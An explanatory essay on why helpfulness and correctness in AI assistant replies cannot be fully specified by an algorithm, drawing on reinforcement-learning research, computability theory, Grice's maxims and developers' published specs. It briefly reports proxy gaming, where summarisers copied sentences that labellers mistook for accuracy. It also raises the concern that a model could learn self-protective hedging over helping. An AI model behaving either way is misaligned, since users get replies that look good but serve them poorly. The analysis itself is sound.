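# Why no algorithm defines a useful and correct answer from a general-purpose AI assistant, and what users' judgement contributes

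## What it would mean to define a good answer by algorithm

A general-purpose AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer system that answers open-ended requests on any subject in ordinary language, instead of performing one fixed task. The companies that build assistants have to tell good replies from bad ones, both to train the system and to check later whether a new version is better than the old one. A short program can do this for some requests, but nobody has such a program for most of what people ask, so the companies rely on human judgement or on models that imitate it. A common explanation is that no algorithm (a fixed procedure that a computer can carry out step by step) defines a useful and correct answer. That explanation combines several claims, and some of them could be true even if others are false.

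Suppose someone gives the assistant ten thousand numbers and asks for them in ascending order. The output is correct exactly when each number is at least as large as the one before it and the list contains exactly the numbers that went in. The second condition is needed because an empty list would meet the first. A few lines of code can test both, and the result doesn't depend on who asked or why.

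A few lines of code can't separate good replies from bad ones when another user writes, "Help me plan my mother's seventieth birthday." The same approach would require a date, a venue, a guest list and a cake. A reply can have all four and still be a bad plan because the mother hates surprises, two of the guests no longer speak to each other, or the venue costs three times what the family can pay. A reply that has none of the four and only asks what she enjoyed last time might be the best possible start.

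A request is the message a person sends, and a reply is what the assistant returns. The end user is the person who made the request and will use the reply. Context means the facts about the end user that bear on the best reply: their purpose, what they already know, their constraints, and what is at stake. A specification states what an output must satisfy, precisely enough to check the output against it. The two conditions on the sorted list are a complete specification. A proxy is a related quantity that builders often measure when they lack a specification, such as the number of concrete suggestions in a plan. A rater is a person whom a company pays or recruits to judge replies, usually to requests that somebody else made, as when someone who has never met the mother grades the birthday plan.

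### Nobody has written the specification

The most modest version of the claim is that no adequate specification currently exists for requests like the birthday one. Current research on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and a score determines which ones training reinforces, assumes this. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) counts a task as verifiable when one can measure correctness against a definitive ground truth, as with a mathematical solution or executable code, and as non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) makes the same distinction formally. A verifiable task has a function V(x, y) that takes a request x and a reply y and returns 0 or 1. For creative writing or summarization, the true objective is a hidden quality function Q(x, y), which has no verifier.

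Some parts of the birthday plan are matters of fact, such as whether the restaurant opens on Sundays and whether the mother can manage its stairs, so "subjective" is not quite the right word for it. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) gives a better description: success on open-ended tasks is ambiguous and has several dimensions, many different replies may be valid, and a given reply may meet one part of the request but miss another. A single yes-or-no criterion loses these distinctions.

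Researchers have looked for ways around the missing verifier. *From RLVR to RLSVR* replaces the task with one that can be checked exactly. The training environment picks a hidden value, sets up an interaction around it, and checks a prediction of that value. Training on this substitute task may well improve a model's writing, but the check scores only the prediction, and Q is still unwritten.

A larger supply of checkable problems does not seem to close the gap either. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared models trained against a verifier with models trained against a reward model, which learns from human judgements to predict which reply people would prefer. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended replies, the verifier-trained models scored 29.9 when trained on mathematics questions and 35.1 when trained on mixed questions from the web. A comparable model trained on 46 times as many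 web questions reached only 30.3. Training with a reward model and chat requests brought the score to 61.2. However, AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model as judge, so its score is also a proxy, and a reward model may favour the same kinds of replies as the judge. The result still shows that getting checkable answers right is separable from scoring well with a judge of open-ended replies.

Somebody could write the missing specification next year. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) points out that prominent computer scientists have a poor record of predicting what machines will never do. But Fox also gives a reason to expect trouble. Even people who agree on what they want from a machine must still state it precisely enough for the machine to interpret it faithfully, and Fox quotes Bertrand Russell on how hard that is: "Everything is vague to a degree you do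 not realize" until you try to make it precise. As a way forward, Fox mentions Stuart Russell's proposal that machines learn what people want, so that people don't have to spell it out.

### The request does not contain the information

Suppose two people send the assistant the same request to plan their mother's seventieth birthday. One mother used to dance professionally and wants a hall and eighty guests, so plan A suits her. The other is recovering from a stroke and tires within an hour, so plan B suits her better. A scoring function whose only inputs are the request and the reply has the same inputs for both families, so it must rank the two plans the same way for both, and that ranking will be wrong for one of them.

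This argument applies even to a perfect judge with unlimited computing power, as long as the judge sees only the request and the reply. It therefore doesn't depend on the vagueness of language or the present state of research. The quality function needs a third input, the context c, which turns Q(x, y) into Q(x, c, y). The assistant can sometimes get this context easily by asking the user. But no amount of asking will define Q, because someone who knows everything about the dancer still has to decide what makes one party plan better than another.

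### Undecidability is a different problem

The strongest-sounding version of the claim that no algorithm defines a good answer uses computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what algorithms can and cannot do. A problem is undecidable when no algorithm gives the correct yes-or-no answer in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

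Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program does, rather than how its code looks. It states that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program has it. For example, an algorithm that could always detect whether a program squares numbers could be used to solve the halting problem. To test whether a program halts on some input, one could write a new program that first runs the old one on that input, ignores the result, and then returns the square of whatever number it received. The new program squares numbers if and only if the old one halts. Since no algorithm can solve the halting problem, no such detector can exist. The same construction works for any other behaviour that some programs show and others do not.

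Several authors have applied this to AI. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI program will always satisfy a given standard. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for any AI system able to run arbitrary computations. Fox, however, uses a formalism built for the purpose and finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a given trait, so the impossibility does not automatically follow.

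Whoever is right, the dispute concerns guarantees about a machine's behaviour over every possible input, while the person planning a birthday wants to know about one reply. The proof by Melo and colleagues also assumes that someone already has a computable judge function, which takes an input and an output and returns true or false. They show that, given such a function and a model that always finishes its computation, a guarantee is easy to build by running the judge function on each output and, where it returns false, substituting a harmless output for which it returns true. They write that the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge function, and for the birthday plan it is the only one.

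A lookup table illustrates the same point without any theory. Suppose people label ten replies to each of a thousand requests "good" or "bad". A program that looks up a request and reply and prints their label is an algorithm in the full sense. It always halts and always agrees with the people who supplied the labels. Any finite set of labelled replies is computable in this way, however subtle or arbitrary the judgements behind it. If requests and replies have a maximum length, there are only finitely many possible pairs, so a complete table exists in the mathematical sense. It would be too large for anyone to fill in, because with a hundred different characters and a limit of a thousand characters per request, there are more than 10 to the power of 2,000 possible requests. Melo and colleagues make the same distinction between what is computable and what is feasible when they note that checking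 a model on every input of a fixed length is decidable though intractable.

The program only stores the labels in the table, so people have to supply them. Ten thousand pairs with two possible labels each allow 2 to the power of 10,000 different tables, and every one is computable. One table labels every reply good, and another labels a reply good exactly when it contains an even number of letters. Computability theory gives no reason to prefer the table that matches what the end users needed over either of these.

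Rice's theorem applies directly to only one kind of reply, a program. No general procedure can confirm that arbitrary code meets an arbitrary specification on all inputs. Yet code is one of the two standard examples of a *verifiable* task in the research described above, because tests on particular inputs are good enough for many purposes. Automatic checks work best on code, where undecidability applies, and fail on party plans, where it hardly arises. This is good evidence that undecidability is not what prevents an algorithm from defining a good answer.

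### Defining usefulness and predicting what people will call useful

The table has no entry for request number 1,001. Builders therefore train a reward model on the labels to score requests and replies that no rater has seen. A reward model is an algorithm that takes a request and a reply as input, so one might conclude that it defines a good answer.

The reward model estimates what raters would say about a reply. If it defined usefulness, people who disagreed with it would be mistaken, but because it predicts raters' judgements, it is wrong when they disagree with it. Even a perfect predictor would repeat the raters' errors. Suppose that raters like a confident itinerary and do not notice that it sends eighty people to a restaurant on a day when it is closed. A high score would correctly predict the raters' approval, even though the plan would not work for the party.

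One could define "useful" as "what raters approve", which would remove the gap between the two. But then no rater could be mistaken, however hastily they read, and if two raters disagreed, the word would have no settled meaning.

The distinction already appears in early work on learning from human judgement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), by researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, addressed goals that are "complex, poorly-defined, or hard to specify", such as getting a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The usual way to train the robot is to write a reward function over its sensor readings, but a simple function that roughly captures the goal will often produce behaviour that scores well without giving people what they wanted. The researchers wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognize the right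 behaviour even if they cannot demonstrate it. People compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and the system fitted a reward function, which the paper describes as a preference-predictor, to their choices. With about an hour of this feedback, the researchers trained a backflip, for which they knew of no obvious way to write a reward by hand.

The Atari games and standard robot exercises had a true reward, which the researchers hid from the learner, so they could compare what the system had learned from people with the real score. The backflip had no such score, so they could only show the result and ask whether it looked like a backflip.

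Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text, and so to what they call "tasks defined only by human judgment". Their models continued passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and summarized news articles and online posts. The researchers also judged samples themselves. When they chose the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, both on sentiment and on summaries of posts; guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the labellers they had hired 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on the summaries. Many of the texts were close in quality, which may explain some of the disagreement. Still, the people who set the task did not reliably choose the same text, and it is hard to see whose judgement a definition should follow.

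The trained summarisation models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the labellers preferred the results to human-written reference summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. They also warned against testing a model with the same pool of labellers who trained it. A model that does well on such a test has fitted the labellers' judgements, but those judgements may not "capture what we really care about".

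### "Helpful, honest, and harmless"

The next step was to describe a good assistant in general. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote that a helpful assistant should attempt the task concisely, ask for details when it needs them, and ideally redirect an ill-informed request. For example, someone who wants to build a website in assembly language, a notation close to the machine's instructions, probably needs different advice.

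These instructions are sensible for a person, but as a specification they leave nearly everything open. "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" calls all three criteria "at least somewhat subjective" and says that whoever deploys an assistant must take responsibility for how alignment is defined. It considers honesty the most objective of the three, which makes sense because an assistant that claims 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time, and a program that has the facts can count how often it is. There is no similar count for whether a reply showed the right sensitivity. An appendix lists questions that the paper's account of alignment does not answer, including whether an assistant should serve people's actual preferences, their idealized preferences or their wellbeing, and whether it should answer to users, developers or humanity at large. According to the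 paper, it is doubtful that anyone will reach certainty on these questions, yet training an assistant may implicitly favour some answers anyway.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), also at Anthropic, write that their goal is "not to define or prescribe" what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. For the most part, they let crowdworkers interpret the terms as they saw fit. For the helpfulness data, workers asked the model for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. The researchers expected human feedback to have its greatest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit and hard to formalize. They spot-checked the workers' writing instead of selecting workers by the quality of their choices, conjecturing that people who wrote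 well would also judge well.

So the published method includes procedures for collecting and predicting verdicts on helpfulness, but no definition of helpfulness. That was a reasonable choice for a study of training techniques. Crowdworkers preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, but Bai and colleagues say this figure does not necessarily represent performance on real-world tasks. The workers were closer to end users than most raters are, since they wrote the requests themselves. But they were also paid to think of something to ask, so a worker who asked for help planning a party may not have been holding one.

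## Replies that are correct but useless

Anthropic's crowdworkers could pick the more helpful of two replies without a definition of "helpful", presumably because people make such judgements in every conversation. Literal correctness means that a reply is true, or meets the wording of the request, whether or not it helps. Usefulness is how far the reply advances what the user is trying to do. Directions, for example, can be true and still not help the person who asked for them. The philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 account of conversation between people explains much of the gap between literal correctness and usefulness.

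### Grice's maxims

Grice began from the observation that people in a conversation are usually cooperating to some degree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*. His cooperative principle is that a speaker should contribute whatever the "accepted purpose or direction" of the conversation requires at that point. Under it he placed more specific maxims in four categories, which Davies (2000) lists. Each is easiest to see in a case where somebody breaks it:

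- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. A man who needs an address for a parcel asks where his cousin lives, and his aunt answers, "In Europe."
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. A passer-by who is only guessing tells a tourist that the bank closes at five.
- Relation: be relevant. A diner asks whether the soup contains nuts, and the waiter replies that the chef trained in Lyon.
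- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity. An instruction sheet reads, "Cut the red wire, having first switched off the power."

Listeners normally assume that a speaker is following the maxims, and they infer whatever must be true for that assumption to hold. Grice called what they infer an implicature. In an example from Davies, one person asks whether there is another pint of milk and the other answers, "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes." The course handout *Grice's System* reconstructs the listener's reasoning. The listener has no reason to think the speaker has stopped cooperating, and the remark would be irrelevant unless the speaker believed that the milk had run out and meant to buy some. The speaker can expect the listener to work this out and does nothing to prevent it, so the speaker has implied it.

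A true statement can mislead in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Grice's example of a driver who mentions being low on petrol and a person who replies that there is a station around the corner. The driver will assume the station is open. If the person replying knows that it closed an hour ago, the statement is still true, but the driver will use up the last of the petrol getting there.

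### Six true answers to one question

Suppose someone asks an assistant at eleven at night, "My flight leaves at 9, when should I leave home?" The flight is the next morning, the drive takes fifty minutes, the traveller has a suitcase to check, and the airline stops accepting suitcases at 8:00. A useful reply would be, "Leave by 6:10. You'll arrive at 7:00, an hour before bag drop closes." The following six replies are also true.

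1. "No rule fixes a time for leaving home." This is too literal. It treats "should" as a question about obligations, when the traveller wants to catch a plane, and so it breaks the maxim of relation.
2. "Early enough to reach the gate before it closes." This is uninformative, since the traveller knew it before asking. It breaks the maxim of quantity.
3. "Bag drop closes at STD minus 60, so plan landside arrival for STD minus 120 and subtract road time." STD is airline shorthand for the scheduled time of departure. An airport manager could use this reply at a glance, but it is at the wrong level for most passengers. It breaks the maxim of manner, because it is obscure to this reader.
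4. "The safest plan was to take this evening's train and sleep at the airport hotel." The last train has gone, so the traveller can't act on this. It breaks the maxim of relation, because it bears on the flight but on no choice that is still open.
5. "If you leave at 7:15, you'll be at the airport by 8:05, nearly an hour before take-off." This is silent on the decisive condition, the 8:00 deadline for suitcases. It breaks the maxim of quantity.
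6. "It depends on traffic, queues, your airline and your luggage, so nobody can give you an exact time." The hedging has left nothing to act on. This also breaks the maxim of quantity.

Some of these labels are debatable. The remark about the hotel, for example, may be a failure of quantity, because it leaves out what to do now. Grice's categories were part of a theory of how people understand one another, and they don't sort bad answers neatly into six types. More importantly, none of the six replies contains a falsehood, so a program that compared each sentence with the facts would pass all of them.

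The 7:15 reply is probably the most harmful, and it also looks the most like a good answer because it gives a precise time and a reason. The traveller will assume that a cooperative speaker would have mentioned any deadline that mattered, and conclude that 8:05 is early enough. Someone who gets the hedged reply at least knows that the question has not been answered.

An assistant can have a good reason to hedge. Without traffic data, it lacks adequate evidence for an exact time, and the maxim of quality discourages guessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a common conflict between maxims, in which a speaker must either be less informative than the listener wants or go beyond the evidence. Often the assistant can acknowledge the uncertainty and still give the traveller a time to plan around, as in "About fifty minutes at that hour, so leave by 6:10, or by 5:50 if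 it snows."

### Adding rules

A developer could write a rule against each failure of this kind. The rule "Always give a clock time" would exclude the hedged reply and "early enough to reach the gate", but not the 7:15 reply. "Always state the bag-drop deadline" would fix the 7:15 reply, but it would add a pointless sentence for anyone with only hand luggage, and it wouldn't apply when the next user asks when to leave for a wedding.

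A more general rule would be to state every condition that could change the answer. The reply would then have to cover the passport's expiry date, the terminal, road works, strikes, the security queue and the possibility that "9" meant nine in the evening. Each item might matter to somebody, but a tired person who has to find a departure time in two pages of conditions will reasonably complain. The developer will then add a rule to be brief, which conflicts with the rule to state every condition. Grice's maxim of quantity contains the same conflict, since it covers both too little information and too much.

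Someone could write a further rule to settle the trade-off. For instance, the assistant should mention a condition when

p × L > r

where p is the probability that the condition applies to this reader and the reader doesn't already know it, L is the loss if nobody mentions it, and r is the cost of reading about it. Suppose a first-time flyer with a suitcase has an even chance of not knowing about the bag-drop deadline, and a replacement ticket costs £200. The expected loss from silence is £100, against a few seconds of reading. For a consultant who makes the trip every week with a small rucksack, p is close to zero, and the same sentence is clutter.

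This rule is sound as an algorithm, at least for one condition at a time. However, p, L and r are all facts about the user, which whoever writes the rule doesn't have and the request often doesn't supply. Using averages instead would give sensible replies to typical travellers, but would work worst for people in unusual situations, some of whom have the most to lose.

Published rules for assistants have the same problem. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used language models to judge whether replies from 16 models complied with statements from companies' own descriptions of how their models should behave. One OpenAI statement required the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to avoid advice that could injure someone if improper, to disclaim expertise, and to stick to generic safety advice. Most models scored badly. Ahmed and colleagues read the judges' explanations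 and found that the judges had marked replies down for actually trying to prevent harm. In one case, every reply they examined failed because it explained how to perform CPR.

Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording and call for more precise statements. More precision would help with CPR, since OpenAI could write in an exception. It would then need to consider choking, severe bleeding and poisoning, and decide for each whether an untrained person with a phone does more good by acting or by waiting. In the same study, the researchers found it straightforward to evaluate OpenAI's rule that refusals should be about one sentence long, with a brief apology and no preaching. A judge can see the length and tone of a refusal in the reply itself, but whether first-aid instructions are good advice depends on what has happened to the person who needs help.

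Another approach is to name a few general qualities instead of many specific rules. Sun, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Are Akpans Trick or Treat*, counted a reply as helpful only if it was relevant and coherent, useful, and informative. The title refers to a reply by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When a user requested a recipe for akpan, a dessert from Benin, it asked whether the user was playing a trick on it. Three paid workers judged each reply, and their agreement on the three qualities ranged from 0.61 to 0.79, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers offered a bonus for naming any quality missing from the list, but in about 94% of responses the workers added nothing.

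The result is better than one might expect for so short a definition. It helps that the researchers used only dialogues with a clear goal and questions about recipes, holidays and landmarks, whose purpose is rarely in doubt. The definition also has two weaknesses. It has no counterpart to Grice's maxim of quality, so a detailed, relevant and false recipe could meet all three conditions. And Sun and colleagues define a useful reply as one that addresses the issue and moves the task forward. Workers can apply this only if they already have a view of what would move the task forward, which the definition was supposed to provide.

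### Wrong in part and still useful

Suppose the assistant had told the traveller, "Leave by 6:10, because the drive takes an hour." The drive takes fifty minutes, so the reply contains an error, but the traveller only arrives ten minutes earlier than expected and catches the flight. This reply would fail a fact check, while the one that recommended 7:15 would pass.

The mathematician Daniel Litt, in a remark posted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), observed that any source on a difficult subject, whether a colleague, a search engine or a published paper, will be wrong or incomplete in some way, and that "Usefulness isn't only a matter of correctness." He gave the example of a colleague who brings him a question. Litt answers from intuition, they realize that the answer doesn't quite make sense, and they go back and forth until they reach something correct. This can get them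 to the key point faster than reading a difficult fifty-page paper. Litt thought that o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model released at the time, was useful in a similar way, though orders of magnitude less so than an expert colleague.

Litt's case depends on who is asking. His colleague can tell when an answer doesn't make sense and question it before relying on it. A traveller who has never flown can't test a statement about bag drop this way. The direction of the error matters too, because the traveller loses a little sleep if the reply overestimates the drive by ten minutes, but loses a ticket if it underestimates the drive by an hour. So allowing a fixed number of errors per reply wouldn't fix the fact check, because an error that a mathematician corrects in conversation could harm a beginner who acts on it.

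### Sound steps that leave out the danger

The flight example is artificial, but *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of advice on digital privacy, safety and security, found the same kinds of failure in replies to real problems. The researchers collected 450 questions from Reddit about problems such as lost accounts, scams, hacked devices and harassment, and rephrased them to protect the people who asked them. For each question, experts with more than ten years in the field listed points that a good reply should include or avoid. The researchers put each question to each of 18 models five times. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, itself one of the 18, then scored the 40,500 replies against the lists.

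The average score was 82%, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT 5.0, reached 87%. But 14% of replies scored below 65%, and the researchers found the most serious failures where the user might be in danger from another person. When asked how to remove spyware, most models gave the technical steps without mentioning that sudden removal can trigger physical violence. An abuser who has been reading someone's messages will notice when they stop arriving. The steps may have been sound, but as with the 7:15 reply, a reader would take the missing warning to mean that it was safe to go ahead.

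In a less dramatic case, a user wanted to copy a file into an encrypted vault and delete it securely. Replies averaged 53%. The models correctly described the value of encrypted vaults but did not point out that putting a file into one leaves the original copy where it was. Another user had lost access to an account on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and mentioned having just created four new ones. Most replies did not use this decisive fact to explain that opening several accounts is a common security flag and would hinder recovery.

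In Meiklejohn and colleagues' detailed results for eleven models, omissions seem to have been more common than misstatements. Depending on the model, replies lacked 11% to 21% of the factual content that the experts wanted, and contained 7% to 13% of what the experts had listed as wrong or harmful. The share of missing content was larger for all eleven models. The comparison is rough because, as the researchers acknowledge, nobody can list every false thing a model might write. Still, a test that only looked for false statements would have missed much of what the experts objected to.

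A rule that any reply about spyware must warn of violence would not suit every user, because whether the warning is essential or out of place depends on who installed the spyware. Someone who picked it up with a free game has no abuser to alert, so a paragraph on domestic violence would be irrelevant and possibly frightening. The same researchers criticize models for alarming people who seemed calm, for example by telling them to be "hyper-vigilant". They also criticize advice that is too expensive, such as getting rid of a device because it might have malware on it. Doing so would certainly remove the malware, but most people could not afford it.

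These judgements are partly the researchers' own. Help Net Security's *LLM security advice looks solid until you check the hard cases* notes that models lost points for staying neutral when a user asked about getting around a platform's ban. That standard is defensible, but others are possible, and the banned user might well have found the neutral reply more useful. Meiklejohn and colleagues write that experts may differ from other people about which tone, structure and delivery are helpful. The spyware and vault cases don't depend much on the researchers' judgement, since almost everyone who asks about deleting a file wants no copy left behind.

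### How developers describe helpfulness

The companies that build assistants now publish long descriptions of the behaviour they want, and the passages on helpfulness read more like advice to a new employee than a specification. Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* (published January 2026) mainly for its model Claude to learn from. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so a single word would be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed, so a rewrite would be too liberal.

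Anthropic also tells Claude to consider the purpose behind a request and the standards a user may not think to mention. A programmer who asks for help with one bug wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them. The programmer also presumably wants the code to stay in the same language. The traveller wants to get on the plane with a suitcase, and an unstated standard might be not spending five hours at the airport. Claude should also consider the user's right to make their own decisions and their long-term wellbeing. These two considerations go beyond Grice, who took the accepted purpose of a conversation as given and didn't ask whether pursuing it was good for the speaker.

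The constitution deliberately leaves out how much each consideration counts. Claude should find the "most plausible interpretation", give wellbeing "appropriate weight", and ask when a request is truly ambiguous. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules because it thinks rules fail to anticipate every situation and lead to poor results when followed rigidly. It worries, for example, that a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations might learn to care more about covering itself than about helping the person. It reserves firm rules mainly for cases where errors would be severe or where people could exploit the lack of a rule, and it accepts that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate.

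OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which has relied more on explicit rules. Even so, OpenAI (2025) described the overarching goals in the October 2025 version as "too broad to dictate specific actions" in complex situations where they might conflict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company provides more specific guidance. Some rules are fixed, mostly prohibitions. Much of the rest is defaults, which are the assistant's "best guess" at what someone wants when they haven't said, and which users can change. For cases that no mechanical rule could settle, the Spec gives worked examples and lists of considerations.

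OpenAI also considers whether a sufficiently intelligent model would need detailed rules, or could work out the right behaviour from an instruction such as "be helpful and safe". It answers that intelligence can often replace such rules in mathematics, where there are objective criteria for success, but that what counts as helpful and safe depends heavily on context and value judgements, which people can't debate unless somebody writes them down. This is a good argument for publishing rules, and it applies to Anthropic's approach as well. But OpenAI expects that some of what matters will not reduce to explicit rules, and it notes that the assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation".

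OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic's position. According to a release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the Model Spec revision of 29 October 2026 groups its guidance under five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, being honest and open, respecting people's agency, and showing care. The revision also gives clearer guidance on using judgement in unfamiliar situations and drops most of the detailed style rules. Those rules may have worked badly, or newer models may no longer need them, since OpenAI had said in March that some of its guidance existed to make up for the limits of earlier models.

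The March explanation includes a test for a well-written rule. A reader should be able to take a realistic request and write an answer that another reader recognizes as clearly following or breaking the rule, apart from some judgement calls at the margins. That is a reasonable standard for ruling replies out, but it helps less in choosing among the rest. "Leave by 6:10" and "leave by 5:30" would both follow the rule for the traveller. Which is better depends on how much they value an extra forty minutes of sleep and how bad it would be to miss the plane.

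## Why the request alone does not settle the best answer

These requests leave out context, such as how much the traveller values forty minutes of sleep, or the stroke in one of the two families planning a party. Let U(x, y, c) be the usefulness of reply y to request x when the user's context is c, and let s(x, y) be the score an automatic scorer gives that reply. The scorer doesn't take c as an input, and a numerical example shows how much this can reduce usefulness.

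Suppose many people ask, "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" Sixty per cent are schoolchildren who need y1, a plain paragraph, and 40% are pharmacy students who need y2, a page on cell walls and ribosomes. Because s depends only on x and y, the top-scored reply is the same for everyone. It fails 40% of them if it is y1, 60% if it is y2, and at least 40% if it is anything else, since no reply serves both groups. Choosing at random doesn't help, because an assistant that sends y1 with probability q and y2 otherwise serves, on average, a share 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) of the users, which is never more than 0.6.

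The argument assumes that no reply serves both groups, which is false for a request like "What is the capital of France?" In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had a language model sort 3,580 requests from five collections that researchers use to test assistants. It labelled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information, with some requests in more than one category. An open-ended request can still have a reply that suits nearly everyone, so 18% is probably the better guide to how often the argument applies in those collections. It may apply more often in ordinary use, since Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, found that over half of 5,000 requests to a commercial assistant lacked critical information.

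An assistant can get around the limit by asking a question, giving a reply that covers several cases, or using what it already knows about the user. All of these take c into account, and all have drawbacks.

### Asking the user

Whether a question is worth asking depends on how much the answer would improve the reply. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, express this as

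V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E(U | h, a, o) ] − max_y E(U | h)

where h is the conversation so far, a is the question, and o is the user's answer. The first term is the usefulness the assistant can expect if it hears the answer before choosing a reply. The second is the best it can expect if it replies now. In the antibiotics example, count a suitable reply as 1 and an unsuitable one as 0. Asking "Is this for school or for a pharmacy course?" raises the expected usefulness from 0.6 to 1, so the question is worth 0.4. If 95% of the people were schoolchildren, it would be worth only 0.05, and most of them would be answering it for nothing.

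A relevant question can still have no value. M R and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what kind of wood the table is made of, but the answer hardly matters unless the picture is for a furniture catalogue. The formula also leaves out the user's time and patience, so an assistant should ask only when V outweighs them.

Assistants rarely ask for details missing from a request. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that they asked a follow-up question for fewer than 11% of incomplete requests. Larger models showed no clear improvement. The researchers blame training that rewards a direct answer in a single turn.

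*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gave code immediately, but the code also removed common words, which the user had not asked for. Another reply first asked about the user's preferences. A language model that graded each reply separately for helpfulness scored the first one higher because it looked more complete, although its code was wrong.

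Wu and colleagues therefore trained a model using scores based on what happens later in the conversation. For each candidate reply, a second language model simulates the user for a few more turns. The score depends on how well the final result meets the user's goal, how much the user had to read and write, and a model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. The reply with questions scored much higher than the one with the faulty code.

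The researchers then had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. One participant liked being made to "think of things you never thought of", while another complained of having to repeat information. But the study required at least eight turns of conversation, so a question from the assistant was less of a burden for these participants than it would be for someone who wanted one quick reply.

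The trained model also asked more needless questions. On a separate set of questions that researchers had labelled as ambiguous or clear, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. If asking a needless question is as bad as failing to ask a needed one, then by these figures the training helps only where more than about a third of questions are ambiguous.

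Zhang and colleagues report a better balance between asking too little and asking too much. They took detailed requests from real users and removed parts of them, so that "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" became "Help me work on this article". A simulated user had the full version and revealed a missing detail only when the model asked about it. In training, they rewarded the model for each question based on the details it recovered and how good an answer the rest of the conversation could still produce. The resulting model asked about more than 88% of the vague requests without asking too much about the complete ones.

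However, the complete requests in this test were unusual. The researchers kept only about 5% of their initial 100,000 requests, and the discarded ones included requests with too few details to remove. A short request that needs no clarification would probably have been discarded, so the test provides little evidence about whether the model would leave such requests alone.

The number of questions an assistant asks also doesn't show whether they are useful. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested assistants that had to work out which object a user was referring to. One that asked questions was right 78.2% of the time, and one that never asked was right 79.2%. Most questions from the assistant that asked were offers to add an item to the cart or to help with something else.

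Users also can't always answer a good clarifying question. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studied software tasks, concludes that clarifying questions should concern information that affects success and that the user can realistically provide. According to a model judge, a small model trained on both criteria matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. The second criterion also matters outside software. For example, the right advice about spyware depends on who installed it, which the person asking often doesn't know.

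The most direct evidence that better questions help people comes from image generation. M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of images, hid some of the details, and rewarded a model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. They then ran a study, with its plan registered in advance, of 76 people over 456 sessions. With the trained assistant, people's images matched a reference picture more closely, and they needed fewer questions and less time. But the reference picture gave every participant a definite target. Someone planning a party may not know what they want until they see a plan they dislike, and no question at the start would bring that out.

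### Covering several cases, or remembering the user

Instead of asking, the assistant could write, "In short, antibiotics damage parts that bacteria have and your own cells don't. If you are studying pharmacology, here are the main mechanisms." This may serve both groups, since the schoolchildren only have to ignore a page they don't need. If it does, the 60/40 limit no longer applies.

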